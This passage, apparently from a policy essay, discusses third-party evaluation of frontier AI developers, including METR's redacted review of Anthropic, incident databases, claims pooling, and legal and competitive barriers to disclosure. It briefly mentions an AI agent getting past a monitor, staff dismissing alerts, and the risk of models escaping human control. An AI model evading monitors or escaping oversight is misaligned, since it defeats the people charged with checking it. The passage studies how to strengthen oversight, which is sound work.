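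A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His compromise seems fair, because fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason for not showing the evidence to legislators in private than for not publishing it.

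The terms have improved since the spring. When METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, as long as it has a fixed end.

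Critics doubt that these assessors can restrain the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews of Anthropic have been too critical to dismiss as favoritism.

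Cotra's more basic worry, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control, whereas accountants can audit a company because people agree on how to measure profit. She works for METR, so she isn't hostile to outside evaluation. If she is right, assessors can't yet certify that a company is safe, and their most useful product is evidence that other researchers can examine, which redaction removes.

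Assessors with access to secret models are another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

### Incident databases and pooled claims

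An assessor sees one company at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to compare failures across companies. The US standards agency NIST would run a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents modeled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, companies would have to disclose severe incidents publicly, and insurers would pool data from their customers. Barkett and colleagues also want AI versions of the NTSB and NASA's system, though they offer no evidence that either would work as well for AI.

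The best precedent for pooling claims comes from anesthesia. In the mid-1980s, American anesthesiologists began reading insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. By 1990 they had found that 522 of 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of the injuries in the two largest groups. Individual hospitals saw too few such cases to notice the pattern. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath became standard, deaths fell and insurance became cheaper. But the profession had already adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, so the claims data can't account for all of the improvement.

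AI claims will go out of date faster. Human lungs work the same way they did in 1985, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months. They point out that insurers therefore have less reason to keep their data private, since it will soon lose its commercial value. For the same reason, a pooled database would probably be more useful for studying lasting weaknesses, such as poor monitoring or careless permissions, than for studying particular models.

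The database would also need better records than cyber insurers have collected. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. This would counter breach lawyers' habit of leaving out which safeguards were missing.

### Lawsuits, volume and rivalry

Those lawyers are right to worry, because a candid report can help the other side win in court. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on incidents the company acknowledged to investigators, and other developers have probably noticed. The law could treat AI investigations as it treats the NTSB's, by keeping the analysis out of damages suits but leaving logs and other facts available to victims. It could also protect individual engineers from dismissal for reporting a mistake without protecting their employer from liability. The drawback is that some victims would still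 find it harder to prove carelessness.

Analysts could also have more reports than they can read. Screening 100,000 reports for five minutes each would take five full-time analysts about a year. Studying the most worrying 5% for four hours each would take another twelve analysts the same time. AI developers have already found tens of thousands of episodes, so they will need software to do much of the screening, and it will sometimes discard reports that should have been kept.

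Analysts can check whether serious reports are being discarded by studying a random sample of the discarded reports. If a sample of 500 contains nothing serious, the true share of serious ones is probably below 0.6%. But 0.6% of 95,000 discarded reports is 570, so many warnings could still have been missed.

Companies may also file reports and change nothing. A duty to reply can make this harder. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release the product. A company could still reply with boilerplate, but the reply would have a date and a name on it, and investigators could later compare it with what happened.

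Rivalry may be the hardest problem. When American utilities began reviewing one another's plants, most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, with a current limit of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and don't have to help pay for one another's disasters. Evidence about what a model can do is also useful to anyone trying to build a better one, as Anthropic's redactions show.

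Even so, developers have some common interest, since a disaster at one would bring public anger and new laws on all of them. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for similar cases. After the Hugging Face break-in, three other developers disclosed some, and METR searched its own tests but found none in an initial scan. How an agent got past a monitor, or why staff dismissed an alert, is seldom much of a trade secret. An intermediary like NASA could remove the details that would help a competitor and pass on the rest.
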